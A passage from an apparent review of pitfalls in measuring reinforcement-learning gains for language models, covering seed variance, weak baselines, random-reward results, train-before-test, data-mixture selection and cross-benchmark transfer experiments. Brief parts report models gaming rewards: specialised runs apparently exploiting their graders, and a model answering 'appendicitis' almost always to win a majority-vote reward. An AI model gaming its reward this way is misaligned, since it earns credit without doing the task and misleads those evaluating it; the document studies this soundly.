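where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true gain. With that many runs, a test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the gain. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, reports a σ of about 5 points. A 5-point gain then takes 16 runs of each method, and a 2-point gain takes about 99. Hardly anyone trains that many models.

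Some setups are much more stable. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model with three seeds and scored the final checkpoint of each, without choosing a seed or checkpoint by its test score. The success rates were 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%, a standard deviation of 1 point. With that much variation, four runs of each method would be enough to detect a 2-point gain, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical training runs of an 8-billion-parameter coding agent scored within about 2 points of each other, compared with a gain of about 5 points from reinforcement learning.

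*Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward functions by how much a model's behaviour depended on its reasoning, with three runs of each. For one of the rewards, the three runs gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. The variation between runs was greater than the difference between the rewards, so a researcher who had trained only once with each reward could have reported either one as better.

### Understated baselines

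A reported gain is the difference between the trained model's score and the starting model's, so a researcher can accidentally inflate it by underestimating the starting model. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Most reported a score for the starting model well below the one in its official release or in standardised evaluations such as Hochlehnert and colleagues'. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when measured properly.

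A low baseline can result from a wrong prompt format, an unsuitable temperature, a tight limit on answer length or a program that fails to find the answer in the text. Reinforcement learning can fix some of these problems, for instance by teaching a model to put its answer where the grader looks for it. Chandak and colleagues argue that correcting the evaluation could produce the same improvement without training.

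They took the better baselines from other publications and did not rescore the trained models. A better evaluation might have raised the trained models' scores too, in which case some of the gain would remain. Their comparison therefore shows that the papers' evidence is too weak to establish the size of the gains, but it does not show that there were no gains.

Software bugs can also lower a baseline's score. Several papers had proposed mixing supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a single stage, and reported that this beat doing them in two consecutive stages. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traced the advantage to bugs in widely used training software. The main bug silently discarded part of the data in each update during fine-tuning, which weakened the two-stage models. With the bugs fixed, the two-stage method beat all five mixed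 methods on tests similar to the training data. The baseline was weakened unintentionally, but researchers have little reason to look for bugs in a baseline that their new method beats.

The problem also occurs outside mathematics. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran methods for training models to make fewer false statements. Most showed the same trend as in the original papers, but none fully reproduced its published results. For one method, every run that used the released learning rate or skipped a preliminary training stage produced a model that refused to answer.

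### Random rewards and the choice of base model

One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), reported an unexpected result from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with increasingly useless rewards. One rewarded any response that put something in the final-answer box, another rewarded only certain wrong answers, and a third rewarded responses at random.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
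|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Anything in the answer box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Shao and colleagues measured the starting model at 49.4% on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured it at 64.3%. If the higher baseline is right and the trained models' scores stay the same, the gain from coin-toss rewards falls from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 to 14.2. Shao and colleagues also found that the starting model was very sensitive to its prompt, and even an irrelevant one could sometimes raise its score a great deal.

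Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about mathematics, so any real gain from them needs an explanation. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, even though it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with useless rewards raised the share of answers that contained code from 65% to about 90%.

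They attribute this to the training algorithm, GRPO. It samples several answers to a question, favours those that score above the group's average, and limits how far one update can change the model, which is called clipping. With random rewards, the pushes towards and away from any behaviour should cancel out, but Shao and colleagues argue that clipping tips the balance towards whatever the model already does often. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler problem with two actions that were equally good on average. An older algorithm behaved as expected, while GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start.

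Other researchers think that the model had memorised the benchmark. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, cites an experiment that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards made its training unstable, and inverted rewards made its performance collapse. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025 also fit this explanation. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

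Contamination may not be the whole explanation, though. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) accepts that Qwen2.5-Math may be contaminated but argues that its own training data did not overlap with the model's. According to the review, this line of work finds the clipping effect too small to teach a model anything and reports gains from random rewards in other model families, which it attributes to the strength of the starting model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random text, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the text came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. In this account, the prompt elicits a skill the model already has, and training makes the skill easier to use.

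Under all three explanations, a rise in the score may be due more to the starting model than to the reward. Shao and colleagues found that useless rewards mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. They also tested two published methods on several model families. One trains on a single example, and the other rewards agreement with the model's own most common answer. Both consistently improved Qwen models but often failed to improve the others.

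The choice of base model is therefore a researcher degree of freedom, and it can greatly affect the result. Qwen models had become the default for open research on reinforcement learning, for good practical reasons, and a researcher who tested a worthless reward only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B could have published a 21-point gain in good faith. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) similarly links several surprising findings in this field to how well the base model already fitted the task.

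In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) measured the base model's influence on individual problems by scoring 18 trained models, most of them released by different groups, on up to 1,532 competition problems. Eight started from R1-Distill-1.5B and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Models with the same starting point tended to improve on the same problems, even though their developers had used different data and algorithms. But across problems, the average gains for the two starting points correlated at only 0.25. The agreement within each group also held on problems from 2025 and 2026 competitions, so leaked answers don't fully explain it.

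Even so, most of the variation in a single model's gains was specific to that training run. Variation shared with other runs accounted for 28% of the variance for one starting point and 36% for the other, while sampling noise accounted for only 5% and 7%. A team that adjusts its environments based on which problems its latest run failed will often be responding to quirks of that run.

Rewards do matter in some experiments. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained a model on synthetic logic problems and then tested it on other reasoning tasks. Neither random rewards nor rewards for the right format reproduced the gains from rewarding correct answers. They also shortened the model's responses from 1,700 tokens (fragments of text) to 1,200 or fewer, while rewarding correct answers lengthened them to 5,600.

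### Giving every model the same practice

Even when evaluation settings are fixed, some models have practised a type of test and others haven't. A method called train-before-test tries to remove this difference by giving every model the same task-relevant training before scoring it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied it to 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, comparing those trained before November 2023 with later ones. They chose this date because developers had begun to describe including instructions and question-and-answer text in pretraining. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 had also chosen their pretraining mixtures by running extensive tests on benchmarks.

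Newer models often use more computing power, so the researchers had to separate its effect from that of the training date. They fitted the equation

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, r is the score from guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. It was 7.3 points on the multiple-choice test MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K.

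They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. None of this was test data. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, so the newer models' lead fell to half a point on both benchmarks, which was not statistically significant.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested whether practice could have caused the original lead by recreating it. They fine-tuned older models on the same data and compared them with copies that had not been fine-tuned.

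| Comparison | Lead on MMLU | Lead on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over those without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further practice for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Another experiment changed only the format. The usual way to score ARC and HellaSwag is to check which possible answer the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it the list of options. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead over older ones. They had a large lead when the researchers presented the same questions in the multiple-choice style of MMLU. Having memorised the questions would probably have helped in both formats, which suggests that the newer models were better at multiple-choice tests.

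The effect of equal practice on the GSM8K scores is harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems might teach an older model how to lay out an answer, but it might also teach it mathematics. The gap could then close even if the newer models had led because they had learned more mathematics. The MMLU result is less open to this objection, since the practice questions came from other benchmarks and Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, describe them as mostly reading comprehension. Such questions can't have taught the older models much of the law, history and medicine that MMLU covers.

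### Practising on the test without the answers

The choice of practice material is itself a degree of freedom. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 worked solutions from each of four public collections, and its MATH-500 score differed by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Because of this, and because many benchmarks have no suitable training set, Wang and Heckel designed a form of train-before-test that uses the test's own questions and the answer to only one example.

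In the first stage, the model is trained on that one example with reinforcement learning. It makes 32 attempts at a time and is rewarded for each correct one, which teaches it the expected answer format. For MATH-500, the example was a randomly chosen problem of the lowest difficulty.

In the second stage, the model trains on the test questions without their true answers. It answers each question 32 times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If 14 attempts give the answer 12 and nine give 15, every attempt that gave 12 earns a reward, even if the true answer is 15. After 300 updates, each on four questions, the researchers score the model on the same test against the true answers.

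Both stages matter. On a test of clinical diagnosis with four possible conditions, a model that skipped the first stage learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. All its attempts agreed, so it earned the full reward while scoring 25%. With both stages, Gemma-3-1B improved from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3% on the same test. A low score before this training can therefore be a poor measure of a model's knowledge.

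Wang and Heckel then applied the procedure to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and various models that other groups had derived from it through reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. The derived models' published scores averaged 27 points above the base model's. After all the models had practised, this gap almost vanished, and the base model outscored several of the derived models. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, however, kept a consistent advantage. This fits Hochlehnert and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning produced lasting gains.

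The starting figure of 27 points is doubtful because Wang and Heckel copied the scores from earlier papers, with the differences in settings that Chandak and colleagues complained about. Their results for a Llama-based model with 3 billion parameters show how much these differences could matter.

| | MATH-500, published | MATH-500, after practice | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, after practice |
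|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 40.5 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| Oat-Zero version | 50.0 | 46.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Difference | 49.4 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 2.9 |

The base model probably scored 0.6% because it hardly ever answered in a form the grader accepted. The Oat-Zero version scored lower after training than in its published evaluation, so different settings may account for some of the narrowing. Duan provides separate evidence that answer format matters. On 146 of 395 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rarely solved, more than a quarter of its attempts lacked a final answer in the required form, and reinforcement learning corrected this.

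### Does the practice add ability?

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But they give the base model practice through reinforcement learning on the test questions, which might teach it to reason better or to repeat answers it has settled on for those questions. In either case, the base model would catch up for a reason other than familiarity.

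To test whether models had simply fitted the questions they trained on, the researchers split MATH-500 into two halves of 250 questions, trained models on one half, and scored them on both. Every model's two scores were almost the same, so this kind of overfitting didn't explain the gains. However, the check covered only models with up to 3 billion parameters and used a lower learning rate than the main MATH-500 experiment. It also didn't cover AIME, where the model trained on each of 60 questions about 20 times to fill 1,200 question slots.

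The split-half check can't rule out the first possibility, because a model would do well on both halves whether it had become better at competition mathematics or had only learned the format. Separating the two would require scoring the models on quite different mathematics before and after practice, or comparing this practice with training that teaches only the format. Wang and Heckel did run the first stage alone on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. It raised the MATH-500 score, but the second stage alone raised it more, which suggests that the improvement involved more than learning how to present an answer.

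This result still weakens the case for the published methods. If brief training on one problem with a known answer lets the base model match the models trained from it, those methods taught the model little that it couldn't learn from that brief training. Whether what it learns is called familiarity or skill, developers need this comparison to judge whether an elaborate recipe is worth the effort.

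Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) shows how the two can be confused. Training raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3% on four years of AIME problems. It also made the model begin almost every answer the same way, averaging 3.2 different openings in 16 attempts, down from 15.6. We can't tell from a list of such changes which of them raised the score.

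### Training on the training set and on the test set

If reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model how to handle a type of question, it shouldn't matter much which questions of that type the model practises on. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested this by comparing two versions of the same model. One practised on a benchmark's official training questions and the other on its test questions, with the correct answers used for rewards. They call the difference the Oracle Performance Gap:

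gap = (score after training on the test − score after ordinary training) / score after training on the test,

with both scores measured on the test. A large gap means that seeing the test questions helped.

| Benchmark and model size | Before training | Trained on training set | Trained on test set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 7B | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05% |
| GSM8K, 3B | 83.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 1.07% |
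| GSM8K, 7B | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler, 7B | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66% |

The gap was also small with a second training algorithm, with Llama-3-8B, and on tests of medicine and logic. Supervised fine-tuning produced a much larger gap. On MATH, the 7B model scored 64.2% after fine-tuning on the test and 42.0% after fine-tuning on worked solutions from the training set, a relative gap of about 35%. Both scores were below the 68.8% the model scored before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning was poor, but it did show that the model could memorise test answers.

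A small gap has two possible explanations. The favourable one is that the model has learned a general method from the training questions, so it does just as well on new ones and gains nothing from seeing the test in advance. Chen and colleagues prefer the other, that the two sets are so alike that doing well on one reveals little about the ability to solve anything else. The size of the gap can't show which is right, because both explanations would produce a value near zero.

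Reinforcement learning may also be bad at memorising, since a model learns nothing from a question it never gets right. After five passes through the MATH test questions, the 7B model still failed 26% of them. A model that had seen the test could therefore score higher than this one did, which weakens the inference that the benchmark is at fault.

The 7B model scored 73.6% after training on a tenth of the MATH training set, which gave it more than 90% of the improvement it got from the full set. This looks more like adjusting to a format than learning mathematics. But on GSM8K, the 3B model didn't improve with a tenth of the data and needed half of it to get most of its improvement.

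Chen and colleagues' further tests give their reading some support. They trained models on 2,000 closely related mathematics problems and tested them on groups of problems that were increasingly different in content. The 7B model gained 7.25 points on the most similar group and lost 2.5 on the least similar, with a steady decline in between. The 3B model's gains also declined. But each group had only 80 problems, so the 2.5-point loss amounts to about two problems.

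In another test, they changed a rule of mathematics in each problem, such as the order of operations, and told the model to use the new rule. The trained 7B model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. They do not report the untrained model's score on the altered problems, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning caused the fall.

The small gap means that training on questions that closely resemble a test can raise the score about as much as training on the test itself, and an overlap audit would not catch the similar questions. Chen and colleagues did not test code, however, so the result may not hold for the hypothetical bug-fixing team.

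### Small models and public mathematics tests

Most of these experiments used open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, many of them from the Qwen family, and public mathematics problems with short answers. Models of this size take little enough compute that researchers could train them many times, and a program can easily check the answers. The same conditions also make large artefacts more likely, because small base models often fail to finish an answer or put it in the right place, old competition problems are widely available online, and scores on a 30-question test are very noisy.

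Frontier models learned long ago to put an answer in a box, so format alone can't explain much of their recent progress. They also receive far more training. Wang and Heckel's second stage uses about 38,000 attempts per model, while Reflection's Beam made over 100 million. Nobody has shown that practice as brief as Wang and Heckel's could make a frontier system's base model perform as well as the finished system. Distilled models also kept an advantage, which suggests that some kinds of post-training add more than familiarity.

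Familiarity could still affect comparisons between frontier models in subtler ways, for instance if one developer has trained on many more tasks in the style of a popular coding benchmark. Outsiders can't check this with train-before-test, because they would need to train each model themselves, and the leading companies rarely release their base models. Wang and Heckel's version also doesn't work for code, because it uses a majority vote to identify correct answers, and two correct bug fixes seldom have the same text. They have not tried it on agents that work through a task in many steps.

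## Does training built around a benchmark help beyond it?

Developers train larger models on whole software projects and simulated workplaces as well as short-answer questions, and they decide how much of each to include. Several groups have tested whether training modelled on one benchmark also raises scores on others. It often does, but few of these experiments included the comparison needed to explain why.

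### Choosing a data mixture by formula

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3* how they chose the pretraining data mixture for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their method follows RegMix, a 2024 proposal to predict good mixtures from many small training runs.

They sorted their web text into 24 topics and trained a "swarm" of tiny models, each with 30 million parameters and its own random mixture of topics and other sources. The swarm had about five models per topic or source. They scored the models on a set of benchmark tasks by measuring how improbable the text of the correct answer was under each model, in bits per byte, where lower is better. They did not count correct answers because models this small mostly guess.

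For each task t, they fitted a function f_t that predicts this score from the proportions w. A search then looked for the mixture with the best predicted average over all T tasks:

w* = argmin (1/T) Σ f_t(w).

The search excluded mixtures that would repeat any source more than about four to seven times.

The benchmarks determine both the curves and the average that the search minimises. An unmeasured skill affects w* only if it needs the same data as a measured one. When Ettinger and colleagues replaced their suite with one that emphasised question answering, mathematics or coding, the resulting mixture favoured that ability. With the full suite, the method gave science and software much more weight than they have on the web, and preferred Python to Java. On models with a billion parameters, the chosen mixture beat the natural one by 0.056 bits per byte on average and did worse on only 13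 of 54 tasks.

The mixture predicted to be best still tends to score below its prediction, because the search favours mixtures whose predictions are too optimistic. Suppose the invented bug-fixing team trains small models with 10%, 30% and 50% of their tasks devoted to bug fixing, and they score 30%, 34% and 34%. A parabola through these points peaks at a share of 40%, with a predicted score of 34.5%. Now suppose the last model was lucky and its mixture would score only 32% on average. The corrected curve peaks at a share of 33%, and a mixture with 40% would score about 33.8%. The lucky run therefore changed which mixture the team chose and inflated its predicted score. This is the winner's curse again, but here the winner is a point on a curve, and the team may never have trained a model with that mixture.

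Training more small models reduces this error, but a mixture that suits a tiny model may still not suit a large one. Even a perfect forecast would predict only scores on the chosen tasks.

Reinforcement learning takes too much compute for a swarm, so Ettinger and colleagues trained an intermediate model on one dataset at a time, for 500 to 1,000 steps, and watched its scores. They gave slightly more weight to mathematics and instruction following, which seemed to help most. For supervised fine-tuning, they added each candidate dataset to a base of 100,000 examples and compared scores on nine benchmarks. Each dataset generally improved the score on at least one benchmark, so they kept some of each.

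That rule would rarely reject anything. If a worthless dataset is equally likely to raise or lower each of nine independent scores, it has a 99.8% chance, or 1 − (1/2)⁹, of raising at least one. But some effects were far too large to be luck. One set of instruction-following examples raised the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions, from 35.7% to 70.4%. It also lowered the score on a coding benchmark from 35.4% to 25.0%, so whether to include it depends on how much the team values each test.

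### Thirteen data policies and twelve seeds

In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether clever ways of choosing reinforcement learning data work better than simple ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 problems, split equally among mathematics, logic and science. Four of their methods discarded some of the model's attempts, four gave some attempts more weight, and three changed the mix of subjects during training. They ran every method with the same 12 seeds and scored the results on 12 benchmarks, weighting the three subjects equally.

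Ordinary training with equal shares raised the average score from 42.0% to 49.8%. None of the eight methods that discarded or reweighted attempts differed reliably from it. The best, which kept only problems the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, scored 0.08 points higher. A team might spend a great deal of effort choosing pass-rate limits for its difficulty filter when the choice changes the score by about that much.

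The three adaptive mixtures beat a fixed equal mixture by 0.16, 0.45 and 0.61 points. All three confidence intervals included zero, but the one for the 0.61-point gain barely did (−0.02 to 1.25), so a small benefit is quite possible. However, Liang and colleagues had two control groups that drew equally from the three subjects, one for each part of the experiment, and their scores differed by 0.77 points. All three adaptive mixtures scored lower than the better control.

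With fewer seeds, the researchers would have reached a different conclusion. After three seeds, the best-scoring way to discard attempts was to keep the half with the strongest training signal. After 12, this method had fallen 0.4 points below ordinary training. Most teams can't run each recipe even three times, so they would have adopted the method.

The top-ranked method also changed with the choice of benchmarks. Liang and colleagues ranked nine methods on another version of the model, first by the balanced average and then by an average of five mathematics tests and one science test. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33, and no method was in the top two of both. This comparison used only three seeds per method, so neither ranking is dependable. But a team with the same runs could have announced either winner, depending on whether it included logic in its average.

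The experiment compared ways of using a fixed collection of problems over 300 training steps. The collection itself may still matter, and adding a new kind of task could have a much greater effect than changing the proportions of existing ones.

### Olmo 3's development and unseen benchmarks

Open developers can measure hidden overfitting by comparing results on two sets of benchmarks: a development suite they watch while building a recipe, and an unseen suite they run only after the recipe is finished. Ettinger and colleagues did this for Olmo 3's base model, holding back four benchmarks until release.

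Some of their training data was aimed at particular benchmarks in the development suite. For example, they generated 100 similar problems from each of the MATH benchmark's 7,500 training problems. In a short trial that mixed this material equally with web text, the model gained 13.2 points on MATH and 13.9 on GSM8K, another benchmark in the suite. The table compares finished base models' scores on the development benchmarks for mathematics and code with their scores on the unseen benchmark for each subject.

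| Model | Mathematics, development | Mathematics, unseen | Code, development | Code, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 61.9 | 29.6 | 39.7 | 21.8 |
| Marin 32B | 49.3 | 26.7 | 30.8 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.2 | 30.4 | 41.6 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.0 | 40.3 | 36.3 | 11.8 |
| K2-V2 70B | 72.9 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 19.9 |

The mathematics results are consistent with hidden overfitting. Olmo 3 led Marin, another fully open model, by 12.6 points on the development benchmarks but by only 2.9 on the unseen one. It tied with Llama 3.1 on the development benchmarks and trailed it by 10.7 points on the unseen one. In code, however, its lead over Llama grew from 3.4 points to 10.

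Another possible explanation for the mathematics result, besides overfitting, is that the unseen test measures other skills. K2-V2 beat Olmo 3 by 11 points on the development benchmarks but by only 0.2 on the unseen one, even though K2-V2's developers had not used Olmo's suite. They may also have aimed at GSM8K and MATH, however, since these are obvious targets. One unseen benchmark per ability can't distinguish between these explanations.

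The post-trained models allow a closer comparison because IFEval was in the development suite, while Ettinger and colleagues treated IFBench, a similar test with different instructions, as unseen. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's scores through post-training, including those on AlpacaEval, in which another model judges chat answers.

| Stage | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
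|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.9 | 37.0 | 69.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 80.6 | 34.4 | 78.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | 89.0 | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps | 93.8 | 68.1 | 69.1 |

Between 750 and 2,300 steps, the score on IFBench, the unseen test, rose by 20.5 points, while the score on IFEval, which was monitored during development, rose by 4.8. This is the opposite of what hidden overfitting would produce, although IFEval scores had little room left to improve. But the training prompts combined instructions from IFEval with instructions from a training set that accompanies IFBench. Training therefore covered the kinds of instructions in both tests, and IFBench was unseen only in that its scores had not guided development.

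AlpacaEval scores fell by 9.5 points during the same reinforcement learning. In a smaller experiment, Ettinger and colleagues found that a model trained only on IFEval-style instructions got better at IFEval and worse at AlpacaEval. When they mixed in other kinds of tasks, the model did about as well on IFEval and kept its high AlpacaEval score. They attribute this to the judge model that scored the chat tasks during training, because it penalised badly formed answers.

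In every domain compared, the mixed run also earned lower rewards during training than runs that specialised in that domain, yet its benchmark scores were similar or better. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that specialised runs partly learn to exploit their graders, which raises the reward without improving the model, and that mixing tasks limits this. The lower rewards may also be due to a mixed run spending fewer steps on each domain. Either way, training reward was a poor guide to benchmark scores. However, those benchmarks were part of the development suite, so the result doesn't show that mixing also helps on tests that weren't monitored during development.

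### Surge AI's coding experiment

Olmo's developers aimed at many benchmarks at once. Surge AI, which sells training tasks, ran a more focused experiment. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes how the company trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 expert-written tasks.

A thousand of the tasks used the format of SWE-bench. Each gave the model a real software project and a request for a change, then ran hidden tests of the new behaviour and further tests of what the project could already do. The other 700 used the format of Terminal-Bench, where the model works in a container and hidden checks examine what it leaves behind. The reward was

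R = (requested checks passed) / (requested checks),

but it fell to zero if any test of existing behaviour failed. A model that met three of 12 requirements earned 0.25, and one that met all 12 while breaking one old feature earned nothing.

The model went through the training tasks about once. Mehta and colleagues then tested it on six external benchmarks, four of which did not exist when they finished collecting those tasks.

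| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Gain | 95% interval for the gain | Newer than the training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 | 4.7 | −0.2 to 9.7 | no |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 | 12.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 | yes |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 | 14.6 | 1.8 to 26.8 | no |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 2.5 to 20.8 | yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 | yes |
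| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 | yes |

Three of the six intervals include zero, but the scores all rose. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so Mehta and colleagues counted the two as one benchmark when they combined the results. The average gain was 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0. The gain on the newer benchmarks alone was also statistically significant (p = 0.004).

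The design rules out several causes of a misleading score. Mehta and colleagues found no overlap between the training tasks and the benchmarks, and nobody could have modelled the tasks on benchmarks that did not yet exist. They also report that they fixed the final checkpoint in advance, tuned no settings on any benchmark and ran no benchmarks other than these six. If those reports are accurate, the gains don't come from choosing checkpoints or settings by their benchmark scores, or from selective reporting.

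Training on the test task remains a possible explanation, because newer benchmarks can still use an old format. DeepSWE requires larger features than the training tasks did, but like them it starts from an existing project and grades with tests. The model was least prepared for SWE-Marathon, which requires complete systems that take hours to build and uses a harness the model had not trained with. The gain there was the largest of the six, but it consists of four tasks, because the model solved one of 20 before training and five afterwards.

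The smallest gain came on SWE-bench Pro, one of the two benchmarks closest to the training data, where a model that had mainly learned the format should have improved a lot. But the model may already have handled the format well, and its score had less room to rise because many of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

Mehta and colleagues also looked at how the model's work had changed. Before training, its failures on DeepSWE were mostly near misses, and half of the failed attempts passed at least 86% of the tests for the requested feature. On one task with 20 listed requirements, it built almost the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put both functions in the specified place and passed every test. The median number of steps on DeepSWE also fell from 150 to 98. These changes are useful to anyone who writes detailed specifications.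 But the researchers mostly read attempts at tasks that only the trained model had solved, so they would have missed any new faults from training.

### What the experiment lacks

The intervals in the table account for chance variation in the tasks and in the model's attempts, but not in training. Mehta and colleagues trained one model and ran it once on each benchmark. Pooling the benchmarks doesn't help with this, because an unusually good training run would raise all six scores. Two of the starting scores also came from other organisations. On DeepSWE, the researchers measured 26.5% for the untrained model but used the published 31.0%, which made their gain smaller. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they had no measurement of their own, so some of the 14.6-point gain could come from a difference in set-up.

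As a vendor, Surge AI has little incentive to publish an experiment that failed, and outsiders can't tell how many experiments it ran. Its commercial interest is no reason to doubt the numbers it did publish.

A more serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. Training a second copy of the model on 1,700 tasks of equal quality and difficulty in another format, such as code review, would test whether resemblance to a benchmark matters. Training a third copy on tasks mined automatically from public repositories would test whether the experts' work was worth paying for. Without these comparisons, we can't tell whether the gains come from the format, careful writing, the reward rule, or extra reinforcement learning on almost any decent coding tasks.

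An earlier result from the same company suggests that format may not matter much. Mehta and colleagues cite an experiment in which Surge AI trained a model on long office tasks that involved no software engineering, and its SWE-bench Pro score rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. That is slightly more than the gain from the thousand tasks in SWE-bench format and the 700 in Terminal-Bench format, although the earlier model started from a much lower score and had more room to improve. If office work can raise a coding score by this much, some of what a model learns from any environment must be general, such as checking its work against the instructions.

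### CoreCraft

A second Surge AI experiment trained a model on tasks unlike those in any coding benchmark. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulated the customer support department of a fictional computer parts shop. The model could use 23 tools to look up orders, products and policies, and to process returns. Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task, and a judge model set the reward according to the share of criteria the answer met.

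The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, for one pass through 1,000 of these tasks. Its success rate on 150 held-out tasks from the same shop rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. They then tested the trained model on other groups' benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Simple | single calls to software functions | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| BFCL Parallel | several calls at once | 91.0 | 95.5 |
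| τ²-Bench Retail | customer service for a shop | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| Toolathlon | long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8 | 25.6 |

The retail benchmark resembles the training tasks, so the gain there is unsurprising. Toolathlon differs more, with tasks such as managing servers and grading coursework. The researchers ran each of its 108 tasks three times, and the share the model solved in all three runs rose from 9.3% to 17.6%, which suggests that it had become more reliable. Its average number of turns per task also went up, from 27.9 to 33.2, whereas the coding model had learned to take fewer.

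Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer to the quality, diversity and realism of their environment, but they did not test these properties separately. They leave a comparison with simplified versions of the shop and a trial with other base models to future work. The experiment shows that a model can improve on benchmarks whose format it has not practised. It does not show whether practising the format would have produced a larger gain, or a less useful one.

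### Growing new tasks from old benchmark problems

Some developers build environments directly from a benchmark. *BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a system that turns solved problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest questions, into harder ones. The system changes the program that solves the old problem until the old approach no longer works, then writes a question and tests to fit the new program. Most such systems write the question first and then look for its answer. To catch mistakes, BenchEvolver compares the new program with a slow but simple solution derived from the question alone. It then has a model attempt the problem several times and keeps the problem only if the success rate is lower than before.

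The researchers used this method to have gpt-oss-20b generate its own practice problems, starting from 880 problems published before 2025 and obtaining 586 harder ones. They then trained copies of the model on the originals, the new problems or both, with two seeds each, so this experiment has comparison groups, which the Surge AI experiments lacked. The first two tests in the table contain existing contest problems. The third contains 35 problems that the same system produced with a different model, Gemini 3 Flash.

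| Training problems | LiveCodeBench v6 Hard | LiveCodeBench-Pro Easy | Newly generated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 64.6 | 30.5 |
| Originals | 45.1 | 70.8 | 33.7 |
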